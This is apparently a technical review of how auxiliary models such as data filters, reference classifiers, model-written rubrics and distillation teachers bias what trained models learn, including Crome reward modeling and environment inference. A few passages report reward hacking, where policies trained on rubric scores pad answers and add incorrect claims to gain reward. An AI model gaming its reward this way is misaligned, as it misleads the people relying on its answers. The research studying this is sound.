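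For example, suppose 0.07% of the test text is in African American English, which is the share of C4 that the dialect classifier marked. A filter lowers the loss on everything else by 0.01 and raises it on the dialect by 1, which multiplies the perplexity there by 2.7. The average loss changes by:

0.9993 × (−0.01) + 0.0007 × 1 = −0.0093

The average has improved nearly as much as it would have if the loss on the dialect had not risen. To cancel the gain, the loss on the dialect would have to rise by more than 14. Random guessing among 32,000 tokens, the vocabulary size in the experiments of Welbl and colleagues, gives a loss of only 10.4, so the average would still improve even if the model became completely unable to predict the dialect.

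Benchmarks may give African American English no weight. Deas and colleagues point out that common ones draw on sources unlikely to contain it, such as academic exams and video captions. The choice of benchmark also changes which filter looks better. In *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of school and exam knowledge, while models trained on DCLM, a collection with more conversational text, did better on two tests of common sense.

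The SmolLM2 developers combined the collections in a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, and kept most of the advantages of each. Mixing filters helps only with text that at least one of them keeps. By Deas and colleagues' count, 0.01% of DCLM's pages were in African American English. If the 60/40 split applied to pages, about 0.005% of the mixture's pages would be in African American English, only a sixth of the share in FineWeb.

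## A biased classifier sorts the data into groups

A quality classifier's bias deprives the trained model of useful text, but Creager and colleagues use an auxiliary model's bias in environment inference, the method introduced earlier with pictures of land and water birds. The method works best when the auxiliary model, called the reference, relies entirely on a spurious feature.

### The three steps

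Developers first train the reference in the ordinary way and freeze it. They then search for the split of the training data into two groups that most violates an invariance condition for the reference. Finally, they train a new model from scratch to satisfy the condition across those groups. The condition is:

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e1] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e2], for every h

Here y is the label, Φ(x) is the model's internal summary of the input x, and e1 and e2 are the two groups. Among examples with the same summary, the average label must be the same in both groups. The condition fails if, for example, the model gives a set of pictures the same summary, but 90% of those in one group show waterbirds and only 40% of those in the other do.

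To find the split, the procedure gives each example a probability of belonging to the first group. It adjusts these probabilities to increase the penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for data that already come in groups. The penalty measures how strongly each group's loss would change if the model's outputs were scaled up or down. The final model can be trained to reduce the same penalty, or with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

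Proposition 1 in the paper gives the best split for a reference that uses only a spurious feature z, where y and z are each 0 or 1:

e1 = {examples with y = z}, e2 = {examples with y ≠ z}

Every example with z = 1 has the label 1 in e1 and the label 0 in e2, so the average labels differ by 1, the largest possible gap. The same holds for z = 0. A new model that predicted from z alone would violate the condition as badly as possible, so training pushes the model towards other features. The proposition also covers the choice of reference. If two groups differ in how often y agrees with z, a reference that uses only z violates the condition most. Creager and colleagues don't guarantee this for a reference that mixes real and spurious features.

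### Coloured digits

In the standard test, a network must tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The test's designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the recorded label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour matches the recorded label for 80% of the digits in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. In the test data, it matches for only 10%. An ordinary network relies on colour and scores 86.3% on the training data and 13.8% on the test data.

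With that network as the reference, the best split separates the digits whose colour matches the label from the rest:

| Inferred group | Colour matches label | Shape matches label |
|---|---|---|
| First (85% of digits) | 100% | 75% |
| Second (15% of digits) | 0% | 75% |

Only shape predicts the label equally well in both groups, so the new model learns to use shape. It scored 68.4% on the test, close to the 72.6% of a network trained on grey digits. IRM scored 65.5% using the original halves as its groups. Those halves give it a weaker signal because the link between colour and label differs by only 10 percentage points between them.

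If only 5% of the labels are flipped, shape matches the label 95% of the time and colour still 85%, so the reference relies mainly on shape. The split separates the digits whose shape matches the label from those with flipped labels. Shape is always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while colour is right 85% of the time in both. The new model therefore learns to ignore shape and use colour, which would give it a test accuracy of about 10%.

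Creager and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the label noise. Above 20% noise, their method matched or beat IRM with the original halves. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, ordinary training did well and environment inference failed. A hand-coded reference that used only colour worked at every noise level, so the failure came from the learned reference rather than the later steps.

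*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison on synthetic data in which the spurious feature's reliability changed over time. The table gives the lowest accuracy across four test conditions. The first two columns show how often each feature agreed with the label in training, averaged over two equal periods.

| Spurious feature | Real feature | Ordinary training | Environment inference |
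|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 57.3 | 16.8 |
| 85% | 80% | 25.8 | 49.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 80% | 15.1 | 56.4 |
| 95% | 90% | 23.4 | 53.8 |
| 95% | 80% | 7.6 | 59.4 |

Environment inference did worse than ordinary training only in the first row, where the real feature was the more reliable one. So the method is most harmful when the reference model has already learned the right feature.

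### Why pooled data cannot settle the question

A developer might hope to detect from the training data whether the reference has learned the right feature. Lin and colleagues proved that this is impossible without further assumptions or information. Their example uses the proportions of the coloured digits, with two possible accounts of how the data arose:

- Shape determines the label with 75% reliability. Colour then follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
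- Colour determines the label with 85% reliability. Shape then follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

When the two environments are pooled equally, both accounts produce the same data. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of cases, only colour does in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. No procedure that receives only these inputs and labels can tell which feature will stay reliable. The paper's general theorem shows that, for any such pooled distribution, another process with different invariant features could have generated it.

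Lin and colleagues also built the second version as a dataset and compared test accuracy on the two:

| Method | Shape is the real feature | Colour is the real feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Environment inference | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true groups | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only the method given the true groups did well on both. Environment inference succeeds on the usual version because the feature an ordinary network tends to rely on there is the spurious one.

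Their own method, ZIN, learns a split from extra information, such as when or where each example was collected. It requires that the real features predict the label equally well under every split that the extra information allows, and that each spurious feature become unstable under at least one of them. Environment inference breaks the first requirement because it can assign each example separately. It can therefore make any imperfect predictor look unstable by putting the predictor's successes in one group and its failures in the other.

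The extra information also has to be related to the spurious feature. When ZIN was tested on recognising smiles in celebrity photographs, with gender as the spurious feature, its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one extra attribute, the same as ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) derives a related limit for a model in which environments differ only in how the spurious features shift with the label. If that shift is the same in every environment, comparing environments can't identify the invariant features.

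### Birds, comments and census records

Photographs of birds suit the assumption better, because a network can learn a background more easily than the shape of a beak. In the Waterbirds dataset, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.3% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Environment inference followed by group DRO raised the worst-group accuracy to 78.7%, with an average of 96.9%. Group DRO with the true group labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%, so the inferred groups achieved about three quarters of the improvement that the true labels did.

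Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for only one pass through the data because longer training made the method less effective. They suspect that networks rely on backgrounds mainly early in training. A fully trained network gets every training picture right, including the waterbirds on land, which leaves less for the search to use.

Another test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with toxicity. Worst-group accuracy was 61.6% with ordinary training, 67.0% with environment inference and 69.8% with group DRO using human labels for the groups mentioned. However, Creager and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose the settings, including those of the reference model. This requires group labels, which the method is supposed to do without.

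The tuning also selected a reference that assigned the same label to every comment. Such a classifier misclassifies exactly the comments in the other class, so splitting the data by its mistakes separates toxic from non-toxic comments. The improvement on CivilComments therefore came from balancing the two classes and is not evidence that a biased reference can find neglected groups.

Census records provide better evidence that the split matters. Creager and colleagues resampled them so that sex and race strongly predicted income in the training data, then reversed the relationship in the test data. Test accuracy was 79.8% with the inferred groups and 17.6% with random groups. They chose the settings using test results, so the absolute scores are optimistic, but both versions had this advantage.

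### Giving a weaker model's mistakes more weight

Other methods use the reference's mistakes without imposing an invariance condition. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model on:

loss = λ × (total loss on the first model's mistakes) + (total loss on all other examples)

The brief training keeps the first model from memorising the exceptions. If it misclassifies exactly the 56 waterbirds on land, then with λ = 20 they count as much as 1,120 pictures, about the same as the 1,057 waterbirds on water. A land background is then weaker evidence against a waterbird.

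Across four image and text datasets, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO with true group labels. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues found that group labels on a small validation set were essential for choosing λ and the length of the first training run.

Learning from Failure, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues describe, trains both models together. A modified loss makes the first model concentrate on examples it already finds easy. Each example's weight in the second model's training is:

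weight = loss of first model / (loss of first model + loss of second model)

If the first model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.6, the weight is 0.17. If the first gives it 0.1 instead, the weight rises to 0.82.

A product of experts reaches a similar result by multiplying the two models' probabilities during training and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose there are two classes and the second model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9, which leaves little error for the second model to learn from. If the biased model gives the correct label 0.1, the error is nine times as large. After training, developers discard the biased model and use only the second.

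All three methods can also emphasise bad labels. In the digit task with 5% label noise, a reference model that has learned shape makes its mistakes on the examples with flipped labels, so the second model would train hardest on wrong labels.

Giving too much weight to the exceptions can also reverse a shortcut instead of removing it. With its default setting, Learning from Failure scored 90.0% on the standard coloured-digit test, well above the 75% achievable from shape alone, but only 15.0% on the training data. Creager and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour suggested. This worked only because the test reversed the link between colour and label, and the test score alone would have made Learning from Failure look like the best method.

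### Choosing a better reference

*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains a deliberately biased reference model on synthetic images that reproduce the bias, then runs it on the real training images. The method treats the images this model classifies correctly as following the bias and the misclassified ones as exceptions, and passes the two sets to group DRO. One version keeps only the hardest mistakes as exceptions. Because the reference model never trains on the real images, it can't memorise their exceptions, so its training doesn't need to be stopped early. The approach still assumes that the pattern it amplifies is spurious.

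*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the groups from an early stage of the final model's own training. It measures how much closer each example's internal representation is to its own class's average than to the other class's, and splits the data at the median. The split is coarse when exceptions are rare. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures pair a bird with the wrong background, so exceptions would make up only 10% of the low-scoring half even if the ranking were perfect.

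In a matched comparison, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% when the groups came from the model's own training and 69.0% when they came from a separate frozen reference. After Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer of each model on validation data with group labels, weighting every group equally, the scores rose to 90.3% and 90.6%. A developer with enough group labels for this refit may therefore gain little from a better reference.

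*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a network's mistakes to propose spurious features and then tests them. One version of the method compares pictures that are difficult for the network with those it classifies most confidently. Language models describe the differences, and a filter discards any that concern the object itself. The method then edits the pictures, for example by replacing the background, and checks whether the network's output changes. This can show which features the network uses, but whether a feature is irrelevant still depends on what the language model treats as part of the object.

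On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.1% with ordinary training and 93.5% when the method could choose from the benchmark's own exact edits. It was only 80.0% with edits made by an image generator. Alavi attributes the shortfall mainly to the generator, since only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits on the datasets with known backgrounds or objects changed the background as intended.

### Removing one shortcut can expose another

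So far each task has had one main spurious feature. When there are several, training a model to ignore one can lower its accuracy on examples where another is misleading. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) showed this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object are spurious.

Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which each feature adds to the score for the correct label or subtracts from it. In this invented example, the bird contributes 2, the background 4 and a watermark 3. The model is right when the total is positive.

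| Misleading features | Using both shortcuts | Ignoring the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Background | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Watermark | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The worst total improves from −5 to −1, but the model now gets pictures with a misleading watermark wrong, because the background no longer outweighs the watermark. The weight on the watermark hasn't changed, unlike in Khani and Liang's lipstick experiment, where removing hair colour made the network more sensitive to earrings.

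A network trained on real bird photographs with added watermarks behaved similarly. When Alavi trained it to ignore the background, accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. When Alavi trained it to ignore the watermark instead, accuracy on pictures where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. A developer who checked only worst-group accuracy would have missed these losses, because that figure rose from 66.5% to 93.4% in the first case and to 85.8% in the second. Worst-group accuracy reached 98.2% when the network learned to ignore both the background and the watermark.

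The losses can be much larger. Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs and trained networks to ignore four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on groups where only the other four could mislead the networks. On UrbanCars, *Just Train Twice* closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds but widened the one caused by misleading objects to 16.4 points.

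Alavi's method also depends on a second auxiliary model, a validator that should reject any edit that changes the bird. To imitate its errors, Alavi replaced some birds with birds of the other class but kept the original labels, which in effect marked the bird as irrelevant. When 5% of the accepted edits were of this kind, worst-group accuracy for the network trained to ignore only the background fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. An invariance penalty made such errors more harmful. With 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. Checking 50 bird-swapping edits was enough to find the fault, because all 50 were bad.

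## A language model lists what a reward model should care about

Alavi's method uses language models to propose features that a classifier should ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a Google DeepMind method for training reward models in which a language model names only the features that matter. Reward models often give high scores to long or neatly formatted answers, because the preferred answers in their training data tend to have these features. Crome is meant to remove such biases without anyone having to identify them first.

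The auxiliary model is Gemini 2.0 Flash. Srivastava and colleagues call it the oracle, but its lists are only a language model's output, whereas the oracle masks in Masked IRL came from the known truth.

### From a list to training pairs

The training data consist of about 60,000 examples, each with a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Gemini receives all three and must return exactly five attributes with importance scores that add up to 1. When asked about a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it returned accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). Gemini then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute at a time, and the preferred answer to worsen one attribute at a time.

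Each rewrite forms a new training pair with its original. The rejected answer about global warming lists the sources of greenhouse gases without explaining why the gases matter. The rewrite for accuracy adds that the gases trap heat, and the reward model learns to score it above the original.

Other pairs train the reward model to score two answers equally. An example in the revised *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026) takes two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, an English Renaissance comedy, and pairs them with a question about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither answer helps with that question, so the pair counts as a tie, however much the answers differ in length or style.

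The reward model gives answer A to question Q a score s(Q, A). The standard formula turns two scores into the probability that A1 is the better answer:

P(A1 beats A2) = σ(s(Q, A1) − s(Q, A2)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A score gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. For a rewritten pair the target is 1 for the better version, and for a tie it is 0.5, which requires equal scores. If Δ is the score gap, the loss on a tie is:

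tie loss = −½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is 0.69 when the gap is 0 and 1.13 when it is 2. The total loss adds the tie loss, multiplied by λ = 1, to the ordinary preference loss. (The published formula has a minus sign before the tie loss, which would reward large gaps. This is evidently a slip, since the accompanying text describes the opposite.)

The scheme assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on the question and on a set of causal attributes, such as factual accuracy. It treats everything else about the answer as spurious. In practice, it uses five attributes that Gemini listed as the causal ones, so any other quality that matters is left out.

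### What the experiments measured

RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers to other questions to the training pairs. Crome scored up to 5.4 points higher than RRM on average, with gains of 13.2 points in safety and 7.2 in reasoning. In the revised version of the paper, these gains are 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1 points, averaged over three training runs.

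These gains are for a 9-billion-parameter model that reads both answers together and predicts which is better. When the same base model scored each answer separately, the average gain was 2.0 points, and accuracy on the difficult conversational questions (Chat-Hard) fell by 3.3 points.

Srivastava and colleagues also varied the tie pairs. The table gives the difference from RRM in percentage points. The last column shows results on reWordBench, which repeats the RewardBench questions with changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases and typos.

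| Tie pairs | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrased answer | +3.3 | −7.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Same question, listed attributes matched | +3.4 | −5.3 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated and matched, half each | +4.6 | −1.1 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that ties make the reward model more robust and that every kind of tie beats having none. Two kinds of tie did slightly worse than none on RewardBench, and ties with unrelated questions, the kind Crome uses, lowered the score on reWordBench. Their benefit was almost entirely on Chat-Hard. Safety improved by 13.5 points without any ties, so that gain came from the rewrites.

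In best-of-N tests, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 then compared Crome's picks with RRM's. With four answers per question, it judged Crome's pick better in 28% of cases and RRM's in 14%, and rated the rest as ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to put accurate and relevant content ahead of style and length, so its criteria were much the same as those in Gemini's lists.

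When choosing between two answers to a harmful request, the Crome and RRM reward models each picked a harmful answer about 32% of the time. With 32 answers to choose from, the rate rose to 39.4% for Crome and 41.7% for RRM. On school mathematics problems, Crome picked correct solutions somewhat more often than RRM.

### What happens to a quality missing from the list

Suppose Gemini's lists never mention warnings about side effects, although such warnings improve medical answers. The tie pairs only teach the reward model, correctly, that a warning about a painkiller adds nothing to an answer when the question is about serial cables. They don't directly penalize a warning when the question calls for one.

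Whether the reward model also applies this lesson to the right question depends on how it represents the warning. Suppose the score rises by u for a warning in any answer, and by a further v if the answer fits the question. A warning is then worth u + v on the right question and u on an unrelated one. The ties push u towards 0, while the original preferences push u + v towards its correct value, say 1. If the model can tell whether an answer fits the question, it can satisfy both by setting u = 0 and v = 1. Otherwise it can adjust only u. With squared errors and λ = 1, the ties would then halve the value of a warning, just as the invariance penalty halved the weight on x2 in the earlier two-feature example.

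Large language models can usually recognise an irrelevant answer, so the ties alone probably do limited damage. The qualities most at risk are those a model can detect without reading the question, such as an honest admission of uncertainty.

The rewrites are a more serious threat because each rewritten answer is still paired with its original question. If Gemini makes a rejected answer more concise and drops the warning, the label still marks the shorter version as better. The reward model then learns directly that the answer is better without the warning.

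Filtering the generated pairs could make this worse. Srivastava and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model on the original pairs. They keep a generated pair only if that model's probability differs from the target by more than 0.2, so that training concentrates on cases the model predicts wrongly or with low confidence. If the ordinary model has learned to reward warnings, it will tend to score the longer answer higher, contradicting the label and causing the filter to keep the faulty pair. The filter also keeps ties on an unrelated question when the ordinary model scores one answer much higher than the other.

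The original pairs can still teach the missing quality, but they make up only about 29% of the final training set, which is 3.5 times as large as the original set. A proof in the 2025 version considers an idealised reward model trained without these pairs, using only rewrites that flip one causal attribute and leave every spurious feature unchanged. The fitting procedure chooses the smallest weights that explain the changes in quality, so the spurious features, which never change, get a weight of zero. A real quality that the list omits would also never change, so it would get a weight of zero too.

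Several results are consistent with a loss of this kind, though none establishes it. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, Crome's accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary reward model and 75.2% for RRM. Giving up spurious features could also cause this small drop.

On RewardBench 2, a harder test, Srivastava and colleagues found that Crome had the best overall score but did worse than both alternatives on mathematics and on following precise instructions. Broad attributes such as clarity may not cover precise instructions, which vary from question to question. On precise instructions, Crome scored 31.9%, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary model and 37.5% for RRM. These percentages fit a test of 160 questions, which would mean Crome got three fewer right than the ordinary model.

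To make the matched ties in the table above, a language model rewrites the rejected answer until it equals the preferred one on the listed attributes, and the pair counts as a tie on the original question. Training therefore penalises the reward model for responding to any remaining difference in an unlisted quality, even on a question where that quality matters. These ties reduced the gain in reasoning from 7.0 points to 4.5. But Srivastava and colleagues say the matching was imperfect, so some of the ties may have paired a correct solution with a wrong one.

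They also replaced Gemini's lists with five attributes that are usually spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Accuracy on RewardBench dropped markedly, so the content of the list matters. But a list that is sound except for one omission could affect accuracy quite differently from a list of irrelevant attributes.

### Rewrites that change too much

The scheme relies on rewrites that change only one attribute. Srivastava and colleagues instruct Gemini to meet this requirement, and they use a second prompt to get a pass or fail verdict on each rewrite. They print all the rewrites and verdicts for the global-warming question, and some of the pass verdicts look doubtful.

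To make the preferred answer less clear, Gemini deleted the sentence explaining that greenhouse gases trap heat, which also made the answer less complete. To make it less concise, Gemini added an explanation that contradicts the sentence before it. The earlier sentence says cleared land reflects less sunlight, the added one says it reflects more, and each claims the change causes warming. Both rewrites passed the check, though it did reject an attempt at conciseness that had lost the table's header row.

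*RATE* (2024) describes a way to correct for such side effects when measuring how much an attribute affects a reward model's score. The method rewrites an answer to change the attribute, rewrites the result to change it back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Suppose a cheerful answer scores 5, cheerfulness is worth 1 point, and any rewrite strips out formatting worth 0.5. The gloomy rewrite scores 3.5, so comparing it with the original makes cheerfulness appear to be worth 1.5. The second rewrite, cheerful again but without the formatting, scores 4.5, which is the correct 1 point higher than the gloomy one. The correction works if both rewrites have the same side effects, but would fail if, for example, the first dropped a warning that the second restored.

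*RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to prevent the side effects instead. Before a language model adds or removes a feature, the method checks that the feature applies to the answer and locates the passages that show it. The evaluation compares these guided edits with direct and random ones on 50 pairs of answers. GPT-5-mini wrote the edits and is also one of the two judges. The second is meant to reduce reliance on a single judge.

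### Why a second oracle may share the gap

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the training using Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, to write both the lists and the answers. Crome still beat RRM, by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench, so the method doesn't depend on one particular language model. The gains with Gemini were about twice as large or more. In the revised version, Crome also outscored both language models when they judged the answers themselves, by 2.9 and 2.2 points, so it isn't just copying their judgments.

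None of this reveals a quality that both lists omit. If neither model lists warnings about side effects, both reward models can learn to ignore those warnings, and their scores will agree. RewardBench would reveal the problem only if its questions happened to test for such warnings.

The revised version compares the two models' lists for 50 questions. One language model counted an average overlap of 3.7 out of five attributes, and another counted 3.5. The overlap can be used to estimate the total number of attributes, just as biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. If the two models chose their five attributes independently, an overlap of about 3.6 implies a total of 25/3.6 = 6.9. Together the lists cover 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 attributes, so about half an attribute per question would be missing from both.

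That estimate is probably too low, because the choices aren't independent. Google made both models and based the Gemma series on its research for Gemini. Models with similar training are likely to omit the same things, and a shared omission doesn't reduce the overlap.

Criteria from an independent source are a better check. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a policy trained on scores from lists of criteria. The appropriateness of its answers fell from 54.1 to 26.0, as measured by separate criteria that physicians had written and that were never used in training. The paper attributes the drop to the method of combining the scores, which let the policy make up for missing the main point by adding unrequested material.

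### What model-written rubrics leave out

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. Many developers now have a language model write one for each question and use the score directly as the reward. If the rubric omits a criterion, nothing else in the score makes up for it, so the effect of an omission is simpler than in Crome. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the rubric checks only the name, the error doesn't lower the reward.

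*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones. Working from the instructions alone, annotators wrote criteria for 1,147 pairs of answers. Judges that wrote their own rubrics were about 58% accurate, and human rubrics raised accuracy by 27 points.

The models mostly missed requirements that were only implicit in the instruction, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's grandparents, or including places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people. Generating more criteria brought little improvement. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which the worse answer looked better on the surface, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions. The human rubrics may also have omissions, which this comparison can't detect.

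A poor rubric can make a model's judgments less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B judged 57.0% of the cases in RewardBench 2 correctly without a rubric and 50.6% with one it had written itself. The paper attributes the drop partly to the model writing the rubric before seeing the answers, a problem that Crome avoids by showing Gemini both answers. It also attributes the drop to the list format, in which each criterion usually applies separately and unconditionally.

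The omissions follow a pattern. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the rubrics it examined gave most of their reward for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and much less for avoiding something, such as a false statement. Training improved performance on the criteria for including things but not on those for avoiding them, and answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is correlational.

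Some methods choose criteria by how well they separate preferred answers from rejected ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that this can neglect important criteria that rarely distinguish the answers. For example, if almost no answers in the training data contain insults, a criterion against insults will rarely separate a preferred answer from a rejected one, so the method may drop it.

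*Rubricon* (2026) searches directly for criteria missing from a rubric. A language model writes an answer designed to satisfy the current rubric, and a separate reviewer lists what the answer still lacks. Another prompt turns the valid complaints into new criteria, leaving out any that apply only to that answer's approach. This could catch the misplaced Paris if the reviewer notices the mistake, but a reviewer with the same blind spot as the rubric's writer would approve the answer.

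### Naming the unwanted features instead

Other methods start from a list of spurious features. An incomplete list causes the opposite error, because the reward model keeps using any spurious feature left off the list. But it can still learn from the preferences to value a quality that nobody listed.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to train a reward model so that its scores are statistically independent of a known spurious feature, such as length. The method doesn't require rewriting answers, which is useful because it is hard to halve the length of a 100-word answer without changing anything else. But the paper notes that independence is a weaker condition than invariance. The scores of long and short answers could have the same distribution even if the reward model overrated some long answers and underrated others.

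Requiring independence can also make the reward model ignore real differences in quality. If longer answers in the data are better on average because they contain more information, a reward model required to be independent of length must still give long and short answers the same average score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead divides the reward model's internal representation into factors that should determine the score and factors that shouldn't, such as length and style. How well this works depends on whether training assigns each feature to the correct group.

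ODIN, an earlier method, learns separate scores for length and quality. In a comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, policies trained on ODIN's scores wrote answers about half as long as those trained on Crome's. The ODIN policies also had a lower win rate, even after a correction for length (41.5% against 59.9%). ODIN may have removed useful content along with the padding.

Crome reduced the preference for length without a list of spurious features. On 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the better answer was at least 20 tokens shorter, it chose correctly 83.1% of the time, compared with 68.6% for RRM. But some of the rewrites directly trained the reward model to prefer shorter answers, because conciseness was one of the five attributes for the global-warming question and appears in several of the other published lists.

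## A teacher's invariances pass to its student

Knowledge distillation can affect what a model ignores, even though it uses no mask, no invariance penalty and no list like Crome's of which qualities matter. In distillation, a student model trains to match the outputs of a frozen teacher model, which is usually larger. Developers mostly use the method to get a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Here the teacher is the auxiliary model and the student is the trained model.

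For an image classifier, the usual loss is:

loss = γ × (error on the true labels) + α × (mismatch with the teacher's probabilities)

A photograph's label might be "husky", while the teacher assigns 70% to husky, 25% to wolf and 5% to everything else. The probabilities contain more information than the label because they also reflect how close the teacher comes to classifying the picture as a wolf.

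### Ignoring colour without seeing recoloured pictures

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether an invariance passes from teacher to student. They trained a teacher on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, while randomly changing the photographs' brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The students trained on the same photographs without these colour changes. Ojha and colleagues then recoloured 50,000 test photographs and counted how often each model assigned the same class to a photograph and its recoloured copy.

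The teacher did so for 92.5% of the pairs. An independent student, with the same design as the distilled students but trained only on the labels, did so for 71.3%. The table shows the results for three kinds of distillation. Contrastive matching trains the student's representation of an image, taken near the output, to resemble the teacher's representation of that image and to differ from the teacher's representations of other classes.

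| What the student matches | Agreement, colour-trained teacher | Agreement, ordinary teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities | 82.1 | 74.0 |
| A late layer, by contrast with other images | 79.5 | 71.3 |
| A middle layer | 72.2 | 72.4 |

The ordinary teacher is a control with the same design as the colour-trained teacher but no training on colour changes. If the gains came only from distillation itself, both teachers would have produced the same improvement. With probability matching, the ordinary teacher raised agreement by 2.7 points and the colour-trained teacher by 10.8, so about three quarters of the larger gain came from what the colour-trained teacher had learned about colour. In another control, Ojha and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with noisy versions of the true labels, which raised agreement only slightly.

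Matching a middle layer passed on almost none of the teacher's invariance, probably because the student's later layers could still use colour. Agreement rose when the student matched deeper layers.

The students that matched probabilities scored 71.0% on ImageNet with either teacher, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference between the two teachers. Ignoring colour does little harm when recognising a husky, but inheriting the same invariance could hurt a student that must separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

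### Attacks, shapes and unfairness

Other properties passed on too. Ojha and colleagues used Grad-CAM to map the regions each network relied on, and the distilled students' maps resembled the teacher's more often than the independent student's did.

They also made adversarial images, with tiny changes designed to make one particular network fail. Of the images that fooled the teacher, 44.2% also fooled the independent student, compared with 48% to 52% for the distilled students. In a second pair of networks, the figures were 62% for the independent student and 70% to 80% for the distilled ones. When the researchers attacked these students with images built for an unrelated network, the rates were nearly equal (69% against 71%). The distilled students had therefore picked up some of their own teacher's weaknesses rather than becoming easier to fool in general.

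Another teacher had trained on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so it relied mostly on shape. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, 81% of its correct answers followed the shape, compared with 21% for an independent student. Probability matching with a low distillation weight raised the student's share only to 26%. A high weight raised it to 50%, but accuracy fell from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%.

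To test fairness, Ojha and colleagues trained networks to classify the gender of faces from seven racial groups. The teacher's training set had 4,000 faces from each of six groups and none from the seventh. The student's training set was much smaller but included 2,000 faces from the seventh group, and its mix of groups made a student trained without the teacher about equally accurate for everyone. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy, but by less for the group missing from the teacher's data, which made the student unfair.

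*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that shortcuts that were easy to detect in the images did the most harm, and recommends removing them from a teacher's data before the subtler ones.

### Where the transfer is weak

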